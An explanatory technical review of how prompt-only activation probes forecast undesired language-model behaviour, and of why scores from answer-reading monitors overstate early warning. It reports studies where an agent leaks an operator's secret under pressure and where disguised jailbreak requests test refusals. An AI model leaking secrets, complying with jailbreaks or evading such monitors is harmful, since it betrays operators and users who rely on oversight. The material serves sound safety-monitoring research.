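# Predicting undesired model behaviour from the prompt alone, and why monitors that read the answer do not show it can be done

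## What a monitor can read before and after the first generated token

A large language model is a computer program that extends a text one token at a time. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that models trained for conversation also work by continuing a sequence of tokens. Some continuations are unwelcome, such as instructions for making a weapon, a leaked password, or a refusal to answer a harmless question. Operators therefore attach monitors, usually small programs that check for such behaviour and raise an alarm.

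Monitors differ in when they can flag undesired behaviour. An answer-side monitor uses at least one token the model has generated. A prompt-only monitor, which some papers call prefill-only or pre-generation, uses only what is available after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates anything.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" Software puts the question into the model's chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The template usually ends with the tokens that start the assistant's turn, so that a reply is the natural continuation. The prompt is this whole sequence, including any operator instructions that come before the question.

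The model processes all the prompt tokens in one pass, the prefill, which in the definition of Modular's *Disaggregated inference* also yields the prediction of the first output token. (The word has a second meaning. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) a prefill is text that someone inserts into the model's turn as if the model had written it.) During the pass each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then modifies one after another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at each layer as a sum:

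activation after layer l = activation after layer l−1 + attention term + MLP term

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that works on one position at a time. A token's activation at a given layer is the resulting vector.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "pick" contains nothing about "lock", which comes later. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) note in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that a monitor can therefore read a representation of the whole request only from the last token of the user's text onward.

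After the prefill, the model converts the final-layer activation at the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the first generated token from that distribution. It appends the token, computes activations for it, and draws the next one, repeating this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Because the model samples tokens at random, one prompt can lead to different answers. The temperature setting controls how often the model departs from the most likely token, and a seed fixes the random numbers. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A second language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer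 or full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. One request for a copyrighted passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones.

The behaviour rate of a prompt x, written q(x), is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour under fixed sampling settings. If the behaviour is full compliance, the copyright request has a rate of about 3/20, or 0.15. This estimate is rough because Larsen's 20 runs mix temperatures and some of the variation doesn't come from sampling. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences on GPUs and noise in the labelling.

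All rollouts of a prompt start from the same prefill. The 3 compliant answers and the 10 refusals diverge only after it, and a prompt-only monitor cannot read anything that late, which limits its accuracy.

### Where a monitor reads

A monitor's read position is the token at which it takes an activation. For the lock question the candidates look like this, under one plausible division into tokens:

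| Token | Comes from | What the activation can reflect | Kind of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | template | nothing of the question | prompt-only |
| How, do, I, pick, a, lock | user | the question up to that word | prompt-only |
| ? (the last instruction token) | user | the whole question | prompt-only |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's; the final one is the last prompt token | template | the whole question, and the fact that a reply is due | prompt-only |
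| First word of the reply | model | the prompt and one sampled choice | answer-side |
| Remainder of the reply | model | the prompt and everything generated so far | answer-side |

The template tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention brings in information from the request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last instruction token cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token cluster mainly by whether the model refuses it. Most prompt-only monitors use activations from one of these two tokens. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) calls a classifier that takes a single activation after the prefill a "final-token" probe.

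Positions earlier in the prompt tend to be less useful for prediction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tests separate classifiers at 20 equally spaced positions between the start of the user's query and the end of the input. The signal of a coming refusal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. A monitor can also combine positions. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) average the activations of the entire prompt into 32 bins and use a trained model to weight them.

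The line between prompt-only and answer-side monitors is harder to see in two cases. Some models write private reasoning before their public reply. That reasoning is made of generated tokens, so a monitor that uses it is answer-side, even if it finishes before the user sees any of the reply. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, start a new call to the model at each step. The prompt of each call contains the operator's instructions, the task, other parties' messages, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies (Raghav, 2026, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*). A prompt-only monitor on the tenth call can therefore read everything the model wrote in the previous nine, and lacks only the output of the tenth.

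### How a probe works

Most monitors in this literature are probes, small classifiers that turn an activation into a score. A linear probe computes the score s = w·h + b by multiplying each number in the activation h by a weight from w, summing the products and adding a constant b. The activation typically has a few thousand entries, so the probe has a few thousand weights, while the model it monitors has billions.

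To train a probe, researchers run the language model on a set of prompts and save the activation at a chosen layer and read position. They let the model finish its answers and label each one by whether it shows the behaviour. They then fit weights that best separate the two labels, commonly with logistic regression, leaving the language model unchanged. They test the probe on prompts not used in the fitting.

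In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) train probes on the activations of input tokens alone, whereas they describe standard practice as using all tokens, including generated ones. In one experiment, they saved the activation at the final prompt token from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, had the model write an explanation followed by a multiple-choice answer, and trained a probe to predict that answer from the saved activation. Fewer than a thousand examples were often enough. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such a probe, which maps the activations of a prompt x to g(y), an attribute computed from the finished response y. The probe therefore requires completed answers only for training.

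A successful probe shows that the label is predictable from the activation on prompts like those in the test, but not where the information originated. With the model's weights fixed, the activation is a function of the prompt. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that an activation adds no information about the outcome once everything that went into computing it is known. A probe can still offer information in a form that is easier to extract. The usual way to check whether it does is to compare it with a text baseline, a classifier trained on the same examples but using only the words of the prompt.

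### Four different questions

Reports of monitor accuracy often run together four things that someone might want to know.

Whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt and is settled before the model runs. A prompt-only monitor can therefore detect harmful requests, as can a text classifier with no access to the model. But harmfulness is a weak guide to what the model will do. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 83 percent of the responses to harmful prompts were refusals.

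Whether the model tends to misbehave on a prompt x depends on q(x), which a prompt-only monitor can estimate if its training data contain enough rollouts to show rates. "Tends" is safer than "plans" here because a model may produce malformed output at a high rate without planning to, and Gao warns that predicting behaviour successfully does not establish hidden intent.

When q(x) is 0.15, a prompt-only monitor can at best report a 15 percent risk for every rollout, so it cannot predict which rollouts will misbehave. An answer-side monitor can improve on that estimate as the reply is generated, and its alarm still counts as early warning if it comes before the onset, the first token of the misbehaviour.

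Only a monitor that reads the answer, or a filter on the finished text, can establish whether the answer already contains undesired behaviour. A score computed from the prompt alone is a forecast, though it may correlate with the verdict on the answer.

The confusion persists because it doesn't show up in ordinary test data. Mishra and colleagues note that in well-aligned models harm and refusal go together on natural prompts, so a score that tracks either one does well against both labels. Evaluations of monitors that read the answer have a similar problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way and warning before it begins, and notes that the usual scores ignore when the alarm came. Separating the three requires data that mark when the failure began.

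### Counting alarms

Raghav's experiment provides real counts for the standard measures. One agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, holds a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent keeps asking for it. A probe at the last prompt token scores each call before the model generates anything. The test episodes contain 1,825 such calls, of which 38 leaked the secret.

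| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call leaked the secret | 31 | 7 | 38 |
| Call did not leak it | about 98 | about 1,689 | 1,787 |
| Total | about 129 | about 1,696 | 1,825 |

Raghav reports that 31 leaks were caught and that 24 percent of alarms were real, which implies about 98 false alarms. The detection rate is 31 of 38 leaks, or 82 percent. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is about 98 of 1,787, or 5.5 percent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are leaks, is 38 of 1,825, or 2.1 percent.

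Three in four alarms were false, despite a modest false-alarm rate, because harmless calls outnumber leaks 47 to 1. If leaks were ten times rarer and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 3 percent of alarms would be real. Plain accuracy is also useless at such a low base rate. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 98 percent of calls correctly, compared with roughly 94 percent for the probe.

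All these counts depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A higher threshold moves cases in both rows from "alarm" to "no alarm", so the monitor raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer leaks. Raghav set the threshold beforehand at the score that 5 percent of calls in harmless control conversations exceeded. That 5 percent is the false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate the operator accepts.

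AUROC measures ranking without a threshold, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Raghav's probe reached 0.98 on the calls in the table, in comparisons between calls from the same scenario and round. Even with an AUROC that high, most alarms can be false when positives are rare, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Gao objects to relying on AUROC because operators have to act on a threshold, and AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would choose.

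### What an alarm before generation gains and costs

An alarm at the end of the prefill comes before any harmful text exists and, for agents, before any action. In Raghav's development episodes, 44 percent of the Qwen3-32B leaks were in the agent's ordinary closing reply, which other agents could read at once and a filter on tool calls would not check. A filter on the output can also miss a leak that has been reworded or encoded. Raghav did not test whether the earlier alarm does better on such leaks, because every secret in the experiment was an exact string that a simple filter would have caught.

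Forecasting from the prompt alone also saves computation. The model computes the activations anyway, and Gao found that capturing one layer added no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067 percent for batches of eight. Ashok and May skipped generation whenever their probe was confident of the eventual answer. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this cut inference computation by 65 percent on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percent. Sampling many answers and inspecting them, as He and Jiralerspong observe, takes a lot of computation when the behaviour is rare and gives no warning before it occurs. A behaviour that occurs in one of every thousand answers takes a thousand samples, on average, to appear once.

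A monitor that runs before the first generated token, however, has no answer to judge. Ashok and May's probes did worse on prompts that led to long outputs, where more of the outcome is still open when the prefill ends. False alarms also accumulate over a task. Gao calculates that with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and ten independent chances, a harmless task has a 40 percent chance of at least one alarm. In the episodes where Raghav's agents kept the secret, the median number of scored calls was 23, and 59 percent of the episodes contained an alarm. Sending each flagged call to a reviewer may be practical at that rate, but halting the agent at every flag would stop most of these episodes.

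Even with a perfect estimate of q(x), the operator still has to decide whether to block the prompt. Blocking a prompt whose rate is 0.15 prevents 15 bad answers in every hundred and withholds 85 acceptable ones.

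## How a prompt-only monitor is built and scored

A probe can learn to estimate q(x) only from prompts whose rates someone has already measured, so most of the work of building a prompt-only monitor comes before training the probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly every step. Its probes predict wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems, but someone predicting refusals or leaked passwords would follow the same steps in the same order.

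### Labels from repeated sampling

The definition of the behaviour must be a rule that labels every finished answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues use a program that extracts the final result and compares it with the known solution. Ashok and May also chose behaviours that are easy to check in the text, such as whether an answer has exactly three bullet points. Deception and dangerous advice are harder to check, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. He and Jiralerspong had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna label 10,640 answers, and they concede that these labels have not been extensively validated against human ones. In the test sets of De Negri and colleagues, who study repetition loops, people reviewed every response that reached the length limit and confirmed 97 to 99 percent of the cases the judge had called loops.

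The sampling settings are part of the definition too, because changing the temperature or the operator's instructions can change q(x). He and Jiralerspong warn that what their models learn is specific to the decoding rule, the chat template and the length limit.

With the settings fixed, the researchers sample several answers to each prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues took 50 from each of their smaller models but only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because of the expense. De Negri and colleagues took 10, and He and Jiralerspong took 4 in their main experiments. Five answers give a rough estimate of how often a prompt produces bad ones. A prompt with a true rate of 0.3 produces five clean answers 17 percent of the time, and a prompt with a true rate of 0.1 produces at least one bad answer in five 41 percent of the time. If the researchers sample five answers to each of these two prompts, the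 riskier prompt will fail to show more bad answers than the other about a third of the time.

This noise matters less in training, where the probe averages over many prompts. He and Jiralerspong found that adding prompts improved their forecasts more than adding rollouts, and that eight rollouts per prompt gave most of the improvement that sixteen did. But they were forecasting the average activation of the answers, so the same trade-off between prompts and rollouts may not hold for labels of a rare behaviour.

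### Activations, splits and weights

Each prompt needs only one prefill, however many answers the model writes to it. Lugoloobi and colleagues consider every layer and every template token that follows the user's text. They find those tokens by applying the chat template to a placeholder message, and they count positions backwards from the end, so position −1 is always the last prompt token. They fit a separate probe for each pair of layer and position. Each probe must always read the same layer and position, because there is no reason to expect weights fitted to activations at one layer to work at another.

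The researchers also divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and all rollouts of a prompt have to go into the same set. Those rollouts share one prefill, so their activations at the read position are identical. If a prompt had eight rollouts in training and two in the test set, the test set would repeat vectors from the training data, and a probe could score well by memorising the outcomes for each prompt. He and Jiralerspong split one collection of 2,660 prompts into 1,596 for training, 532 for validation and 532 for testing, and kept each prompt's four answers in the same set.

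Lugoloobi and colleagues train their probes with ridge regression when the target is a success rate and logistic regression when it is a yes-or-no outcome. They penalise large weights in both. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of entries and the training set may be small. For programming problems, they have only 458 training prompts. With more weights than prompts, a probe without a penalty can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. They try eight penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 10,000.

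Researchers choose the layer, position and penalty that do best on the validation prompts, then run the chosen probe on the test prompts exactly once. Choosing on the test prompts would inflate the score through luck. For example, if someone compared 160 probes with no predictive power and independent errors on a test with 100 cases of each label, the best would still reach an AUROC of about 0.6. The search is necessary because there is no standard layer to use. Ashok and May found that early layers did poorly on all their tasks, while the choice between middle and late layers depended on the dataset.

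The threshold also comes from validation data. De Negri and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of harmless validation responses raising an alarm within the false-alarm budget, and leave it unchanged for the test. With 400 harmless responses and a budget of 5 percent, at most 20 may raise an alarm, so the threshold is just above the 21st highest score. Their monitors run during generation, but the same rule works for a score computed from the prompt. Each harmless answer counts as a separate case. If the monitor flags a prompt that produces bad answers at a rate of 0.3, the seven harmless answers in every ten all count as false alarms.

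Operators can also certify thresholds at a stated level of confidence, as Gao does, to allow for chance in the validation sample. Or they can let the model generate normally when the probe's confidence is low, as Ashok and May do.

### The test and its baselines

A probe can do well on test prompts from the same sources as its training prompts without having learned much about the behaviour. If most of the harmful prompts came from one collection and most of the harmless ones from another, the probe could separate them by writing style alone. De Negri and colleagues therefore drew their 3,630 prompts from seven sources and used two of those sources, with 1,200 prompts, only for testing. For two groups of tasks, Ashok and May similarly trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. Lugoloobi and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether a probe trained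 on mathematics works on programming.

The probe needs to be compared with simple baselines on the same test prompts. The simplest baseline always predicts the more common label. In one setting tested by Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B got 92 percent of the mathematics problems right. This baseline would therefore have an accuracy of 92 percent but an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe.

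The text baseline is harder to beat. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit a linear model to TF-IDF features, which are a prompt's word counts with more weight given to words that few prompts contain. They use the same choice of penalties as for the probe. They fit another model to prompt length in words alone. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, they report how well each method orders the problems by the model's success rate, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation. For both Qwen2.5-Math models, the probe reached 0.64, TF-IDF 0.47 and prompt length 0.27. But when a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a single answer to each mathematics problem, prompt length predicted success better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

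### The highest AUROC a prompt-only monitor can reach

If the model samples its answers at random, even a perfect prompt-only monitor may score well below 1.0. The gap depends on how much the behaviour rate varies between prompts.

If two prompts x and x' are drawn independently and one answer is sampled for each, the probability that the answer to x is bad and the answer to x' is good is q(x)(1 − q(x')). The probability of the reverse is q(x')(1 − q(x)). The first probability minus the second is q(x) − q(x'). Ranking the prompt with the higher behaviour rate above the other is therefore always more likely to be correct, so no prompt-only score can rank better than q(x). Any score that rises whenever q(x) rises does equally well. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, proves this for yes-or-no labels in general.

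A monitor that ranks by q(x) gets the pair right with the larger of those two probabilities. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Here the sum is q(x) + q(x') − 2q(x)q(x') and the gap is |q(x) − q(x')|. Since the prompts are independent, the sum averages 2p(1−p) over all pairs, where p is the overall rate of bad answers. The monitor therefore gets a pair right with average probability p(1−p) + ½E|q(X) − q(X')|, where E is the average over pairs of prompts.

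AUROC considers only pairs with one bad answer and one good one, and such pairs come up with probability 2p(1−p). Dividing by that gives the limit:

highest AUROC = 1/2 + E|q(X) − q(X')| / (4p(1−p))

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) contains the same formula in different notation, and it also follows from two results that Clémençon and colleagues give for ranking error. (A reader who checks their paper will find ½p(1−p) as the largest possible average gap. That looks like a misprint. If every rate is 0 or 1, the average gap is 2p(1−p), and the limit is 1.)

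The cases in this table are illustrations with made-up rates:

| Behaviour rates | Overall rate p | Average gap | Highest prompt-only AUROC | AUROC of a perfect answer-side monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prompts at 0.3, half at 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.656 | 1.0 |
| Half the prompts at 0.98, half at 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Every prompt at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the top two rows, the average gap is half the difference between the rates, because two random prompts come from different halves only half the time. For the top row, the formula gives 1/2 + 0.1/0.64, or 0.656.

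The last column is the same in every row because a monitor that reads finished answers can score 1.0 whether the prompt determines the outcome almost completely, barely or not at all. Its score is therefore not evidence that a warning before generation is possible.

An AUROC of 0.656 is also less useful than it may sound. With 1,000 prompts from the top row and one answer to each, the 500 prompts with a bad-answer rate of 0.3 produce 150 bad answers and 350 good ones, and the 500 with a rate of 0.1 produce 50 bad and 450 good. Flagging every prompt in the riskier group catches 150 of the 200 bad answers, or 75 percent, but raises false alarms on 350 of the 800 good ones, or 43.75 percent. An operator who can accept false alarms on only 5 percent of good answers could flag about one in nine of the riskier prompts, chosen at random because they all have the same rate, and would catch less than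 9 percent of the bad answers. More training data cannot improve these results, because the monitor already has the exact rate for every prompt.

Medicine has the same problem. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people, gave each an exact risk of illness, and let chance decide who fell ill. Using the exact risk as the score gave an AUROC of 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most lay near 0 or 1. For the even spread, the formula also gives 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83, since p is 0.5 and two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average.

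Computing the limit for a real model requires the true rates, and using measured rates instead makes the limit look too high. Suppose every prompt has a true rate of 0.5 and gets four rollouts. The measured rates will scatter between 0 and 1 by chance, and the formula will give about 0.77 when the true limit is 0.5. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by measuring the rates on one batch of rollouts and testing how well they rank a second batch. The result tends to be somewhat too low, because noisy rates rank worse than exact ones.

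### Greedy decoding and the choice of target

Greedy decoding (running the model at temperature 0) removes the limit, because each prompt then has a single answer, every rate is 0 or 1, and the highest possible AUROC is 1. A probe that scores 0.8 under random sampling may be as good as any prompt-only monitor can be, but the same score under greedy decoding means that the prompt determines the outcome and the probe can't fully predict it from the activation. The training set may be too small, a linear formula may be too simple, or the outcome may depend on computation that the model does only while it writes. A little of the shortfall can also come from the label changes that Larsen saw even at temperature 0.

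Lugoloobi and colleagues compared greedy answers with a majority vote, which takes the most frequent result of five sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on greedy answers and 0.76 on the vote, and they suggest that greedy decoding makes the target less noisy. But the probe scored 0.79 on greedy answers and 0.80 on the vote for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.68 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a higher limit evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score. Voting also removes some of the randomness. If a model had only two possible results and got the right one 70 percent of the time, the majority of five would be right 84 percent of the time.

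Predicting a rate calls for a different score than predicting a single answer. In the case with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a monitor that reported exactly those rates would still have an AUROC of 0.656 on single answers. A monitor that reported 0.9 and 0.8 would greatly overstate the risk but have the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Dalen therefore wants calibration measures to decide whether a risk score is fit for use. Of the cases with a predicted risk of 25 percent, about 25 percent should turn out bad.

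Lugoloobi and colleagues treat the targets separately and conclude that a yes-or-no outcome is more predictable than a success rate. Their figures don't quite support this conclusion, because they score rates by rank correlation on the competition problems and outcomes by AUROC averaged over three other sets of mathematics problems. The two measures use different scales, so an AUROC of 0.8 is not necessarily a better result than a correlation of 0.64.

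### What the activation adds to the prompt

Gao proves that an activation adds no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the prompt. Let O be everything in the model's context, A the activation and Y the outcome. The prefill computes A from O, so A = f(O) for some fixed function f. Any alarm rule h(A) can therefore be written as h(f(O)), which is a rule that uses the text. So the best rule based on the text does at least as well as the best one based on the activation. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0.

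The proof assumes a text classifier with unlimited power, but real text baselines have very little. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the digits in its prompt add up to an even number. The prompt fully determines whether it misbehaves, but a classifier that counts words would need an enormous number of examples to find the rule. If the model's twelfth layer represents whether the sum is even, a linear probe on that layer might learn the rule from a few hundred prompts.

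A probe's lead over a text baseline is best understood as evidence that the model has already computed part of the link between the prompt's words and the outcome, which the baseline would have to compute itself. The lead shrinks or disappears as the baseline gets stronger. On LASR, a public benchmark for predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, Gao combined word features with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the same prompt. That baseline reached an AUROC of 0.899, against 0.934 for the probe.

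The comparison between the probe and the baseline is fair only if both have the same text. A baseline trained on the user's message alone lacks the operator's instructions, which the activation reflects. If those instructions vary from prompt to prompt, the probe may score higher only because it had more information. Gao asks researchers to state when the baseline lacks any input that contributed to the activation.

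### How scores on answers mislead

Answer-side monitors most often score well because they read the same answer the judge read to assign the label, so they can reach the same verdict without predicting anything. Comparisons between answer-side and prompt-only monitors include this advantage. He and Jiralerspong's answer-side probe scores each of a prompt's four answers separately, while a prompt-only monitor gives all four the same score. The gap in performance therefore reflects both the randomness of sampling and whatever the prompt-only monitor missed in the prompt. Training the prompt-only monitor better could reduce only the second part of the gap.

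Rollouts of the same prompt can also end up in both the training and test sets. Answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so an answer-side probe's score may reflect how often that prompt went wrong in training. Splitting by prompt prevents this only if researchers catch duplicate requests. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in LASR's published split also occur in the training data. Checking the effect of this overlap required scoring the 762 new requests separately. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.942, slightly higher than on the full test set, so the overlap did not inflate the result.

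The length of an answer can also reveal how the model behaved. Many refusals are short, and a model stuck in a loop writes until it reaches the limit, so De Negri and colleagues could classify such responses almost perfectly with a rule that checks only length. A prompt-only monitor cannot use answer length because it runs before the first token is generated. If a probe reads the last token of an answer, or an average over all its tokens, part of its score may come from length. Researchers can find out how much by scoring length alone on the same test.

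Finally, a probe trained on answer tokens may not work on prompt tokens. If its weights depend on traces of the answer's own words, it will have little signal at the end of the prompt, and a threshold set on answer scores may no longer give the same false-alarm rate. He and Jiralerspong therefore train a model to forecast the answer's activations from the prompt's activations, and apply their answer probes to that forecast rather than to the raw prompt activations.

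Even a small change in which token a probe reads can affect its score. Lugoloobi and colleagues say that their probes are sensitive to this choice, although all the candidate tokens lie within the closing template. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes that predict whether a model will emit a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks when it read the position just before the reasoning begins, and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks, while on a third some probes reached about 0.70 towards the end. A score at one position does not show how well a probe will do at another, so a probe that reads the answer must be retrained, or at least retested, at the last prompt token before anyone can call it an early warning.

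## Abstention, format errors and correctness predicted from the question

Ashok and May trained their probes at the last prompt token, so their scores measure how well the probes predict behaviour before the model answers. Their results differ between versions of the paper. The figures below come from the first version (February 2025), except for one from the abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

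### A probe that can decline to predict

The researchers took questions from eight multiple-choice datasets and cut each question to two options, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one. One test question asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone. Llama 3.1 8B first explains that these cells break bone down, then picks option B. The probe has to predict that choice from the layer-18 activation at the colon that ends the prompt.

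The linear probe beat chance on all eight datasets, but by very different margins. It predicted the model's eventual choice 88 percent of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, and did poorly on medical exam questions. Ashok and May call this percentage the probe's consistency, because it measures how often the probe matches the model's choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

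Because acting on every prediction would be risky on the harder datasets, they let the probe defer, an approach known as selective prediction. The probe assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the system skips generation only if the highest one reaches a threshold q. The researchers choose the lowest q that satisfies this condition on the validation data:

(cases with top probability ≥ q and a correct prediction) / (cases with top probability ≥ q) ≥ α

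They set α, the accuracy the probe must reach on validation cases, to 0.9. Suppose there are 200 validation cases. With the threshold q at 0.6, the probe predicts on 150 and gets 120 right, or 80 percent. With q at 0.85, it predicts on 60 and gets 54 right, or 90 percent. If no lower threshold reaches 90 percent, q is set to 0.85 and the probe defers on the other 140 cases. If no threshold reaches 90 percent, it defers on every case. On the eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes made predictions for 37 percent of test questions on average.

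### What the conformal guarantee covers

Ashok and May present this rule as a form of conformal prediction and say the probe predicts only when it has a provable guarantee on its error. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes conformal prediction as a method for building sets of answers that contain the correct one with high probability. Depending on how it works, such a guarantee may or may not also limit errors among the cases where a probe makes a prediction.

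*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. It starts with n calibration cases whose labels are known. Each gets a score that is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability, for example 1 minus that probability. If ε is the error rate the operator will accept, the threshold is the score at rank (1−ε)(n+1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and ε = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. As long as the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the following holds:

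P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is an average over all cases, and it applies to sets of options. Suppose a probe names a single option on 200 of 1,000 two-option questions and includes both options on the other 800. Those 800 sets always contain the right answer, so any misses fall among the other 200. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows 100 misses, so the probe could meet it while being right on only half of the questions where it named a single option.

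Ashok and May avoid sets with two labels and treat an empty set as a deferral. But an empty set never contains the true label, so each deferral counts as a miss. A 90 percent guarantee would then require correct predictions on at least 90 percent of all cases, including the deferred ones. Accuracy among the predictions would also have to be at least 90 percent, so in this version the guarantee does carry over. The trouble is that a probe that defers on more than a tenth of cases cannot meet it, and most of their probes defer far more often. (The notation hides the problem. In their statement of the guarantee, α is the error they accept, while in the threshold rule it is the accuracy they require. Putting the rule's 0.9 into the guarantee gives a minimum of 10 percent.)

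The threshold rule checks only accuracy on the validation cases and makes no allowance for chance. If 20 validation cases lie above some threshold and the probe's true accuracy there is 80 percent, it will get at least 18 of them (90 percent) right about 21 percent of the time. Searching many thresholds for the lowest one that qualifies makes a lucky pass more likely. In one of the format experiments, consistency on test data fell to 84 percent, below the target. The 90 percent figures that Ashok and May report are therefore measurements on particular test sets, and the conformal theorem does not guarantee them elsewhere.

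Other guarantees for selective prediction need the same care. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* mentions earlier work that bounds the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If that bound is 5 percent and the system answers 15 percent of cases, up to a third of its answers could be wrong. An operator who wants assurance about the accuracy of the predictions the system does make can fix the threshold before checking it on fresh labelled cases. Getting 95 out of 100 predictions right would support a true accuracy of at least about 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

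### Skipping the explanation on 27 datasets

The 65 percent average saving in computation covers five kinds of classification: multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact verification. The smallest saving on any dataset was 4.7 percent. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.34 percentage points, which the abstract reports as "no more than 1.4%", and 14 of the 27 datasets had no loss.

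Average accuracy even rose by 0.46 points. Ashok and May found that the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong. With only two options, the probe picks the correct one whenever it mispredicts a wrong answer, so it corrects some of the model's mistakes.

These results show that the activation can replace a written explanation on such tasks, but Ashok and May report no text baseline, so it is unclear how much the activation adds to what the prompt's words already predict. For a film review, an ordinary sentiment classifier would often agree with the model's eventual verdict because both are usually right. Ashok and May also compare their system only with generating the full explanation and answer, although asking the same model for just the label would avoid most of the same tokens.

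In their tests on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that the probe had not seen in training, the average saving was higher, at 81 percent, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The two average savings come from different collections of datasets, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a cautious probe should defer more often on unfamiliar material, and there is no evidence in these figures that this one did.

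### Abstention, format and confidence

The same method can predict whether a model will decline to answer. Two of the datasets, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, mix ordinary questions with questions that have no known answer. The prompt includes examples of reasoning aloud and then either answering or abstaining. A third dataset, WildJailbreak, mixes harmless requests with malicious ones, some of which are disguised to get past a model's safety training.

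| What the probe predicts | Share of cases with a prediction | Consistency on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Abstention, SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Failure to produce the requested JSON | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |
| Low confidence in the answer | typically about 4% | high, by the researchers' description |

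The most impressive-looking figure, 83 percent, is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with the others. To the extent that the model obeyed, predicting a refusal was the same task as recognising a malicious request, so a text classifier that does the latter would also do well. The useful test cases are those where the model disobeyed, such as malicious requests it answered. The two sets of unanswerable questions have a milder version of this problem, because the instruction there ties abstention to a property of the question.

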